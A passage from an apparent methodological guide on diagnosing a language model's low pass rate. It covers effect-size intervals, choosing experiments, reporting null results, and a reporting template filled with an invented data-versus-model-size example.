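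The model with more data and steps scored 4 points higher than the larger model, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −3 to 11, so the developer can't be confident that more data would beat a larger model on pass rate alone. The developer doesn't need to settle that question if running costs have to stay the same, because that requirement already rules out the larger model.

The developer can't use effect sizes to rank an untested cause, such as the reward model in this example, or to choose the next experiment. It can use rough probabilities to plan its experiments and effect sizes to report what it found. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) combines the two aims by choosing experiments for the information they provide about both the right family of models and its parameters. For this developer, these would correspond to the main cause and the gain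 from its remedy. Repeating the data experiment could therefore be worthwhile even if it left the ranking unchanged, because it would narrow the interval around the 10-point gain.

### Reporting the diagnosis

A report should include the experiments that found no gain, because those results rule out large effects and save other teams from repeating the work. Potamitis and colleagues do this for each suspected source of variation between runs, listing what they changed, how the average and the spread responded, and what they concluded. They also name causes they didn't test, including training data and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Verma labels every number with the evidence behind it and the location of the run's records, so readers can trace a claim to its source.

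The template below is filled in with the invented example.

| Item to report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Measure and baseline | Pass rate on 500 prompts with greedy decoding; 40% for the original model and 55% for a released model |
| Claimed main cause | Too little instruction data, for a developer with 40 GPU-hours, the means to collect 60,000 examples and no room for higher running costs |
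| Predictions | The table of probabilities, with the date it was written and any later changes |
| Positive results | Four times the data and steps gained 10 points (3 to 17); the larger model gained 6 (−1 to 13) |
| Null results | Greedy decoding gained 2 points (−1 to 5); four times the steps gained 1 (−6 to 8) |
| Sensitivity | The probability for data is 0.66 from three results, 0.50 to 0.53 with less certain predictions, and 0.31 or 0.60 with the larger model included |
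| Shared risks | One seed for each model, one baseline run and one requirement checker |
| Not tested | Training with an exact checker as the reward; pretraining; reinforcement learning settings |
| What would overturn the claim | A gain below 5 points in a repeat with three new seeds for each model, or an equal gain from another remedy at lower cost |
| Records | Location of the data, settings, seeds, responses and scores for every run, including failed ones |

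Before repeating the experiment, the developer should decide what result would overturn the claim. With three new seeds for each model, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 2.0 points. The measured gain then has less than a 1% chance of falling below 5 points if the true gain is 10, and less than a 1% chance of reaching 5 if the true gain is zero. If the true gain is near 5, the measured gain could fall on either side of that threshold, so the developer should report the interval as well as whether the claim was overturned.
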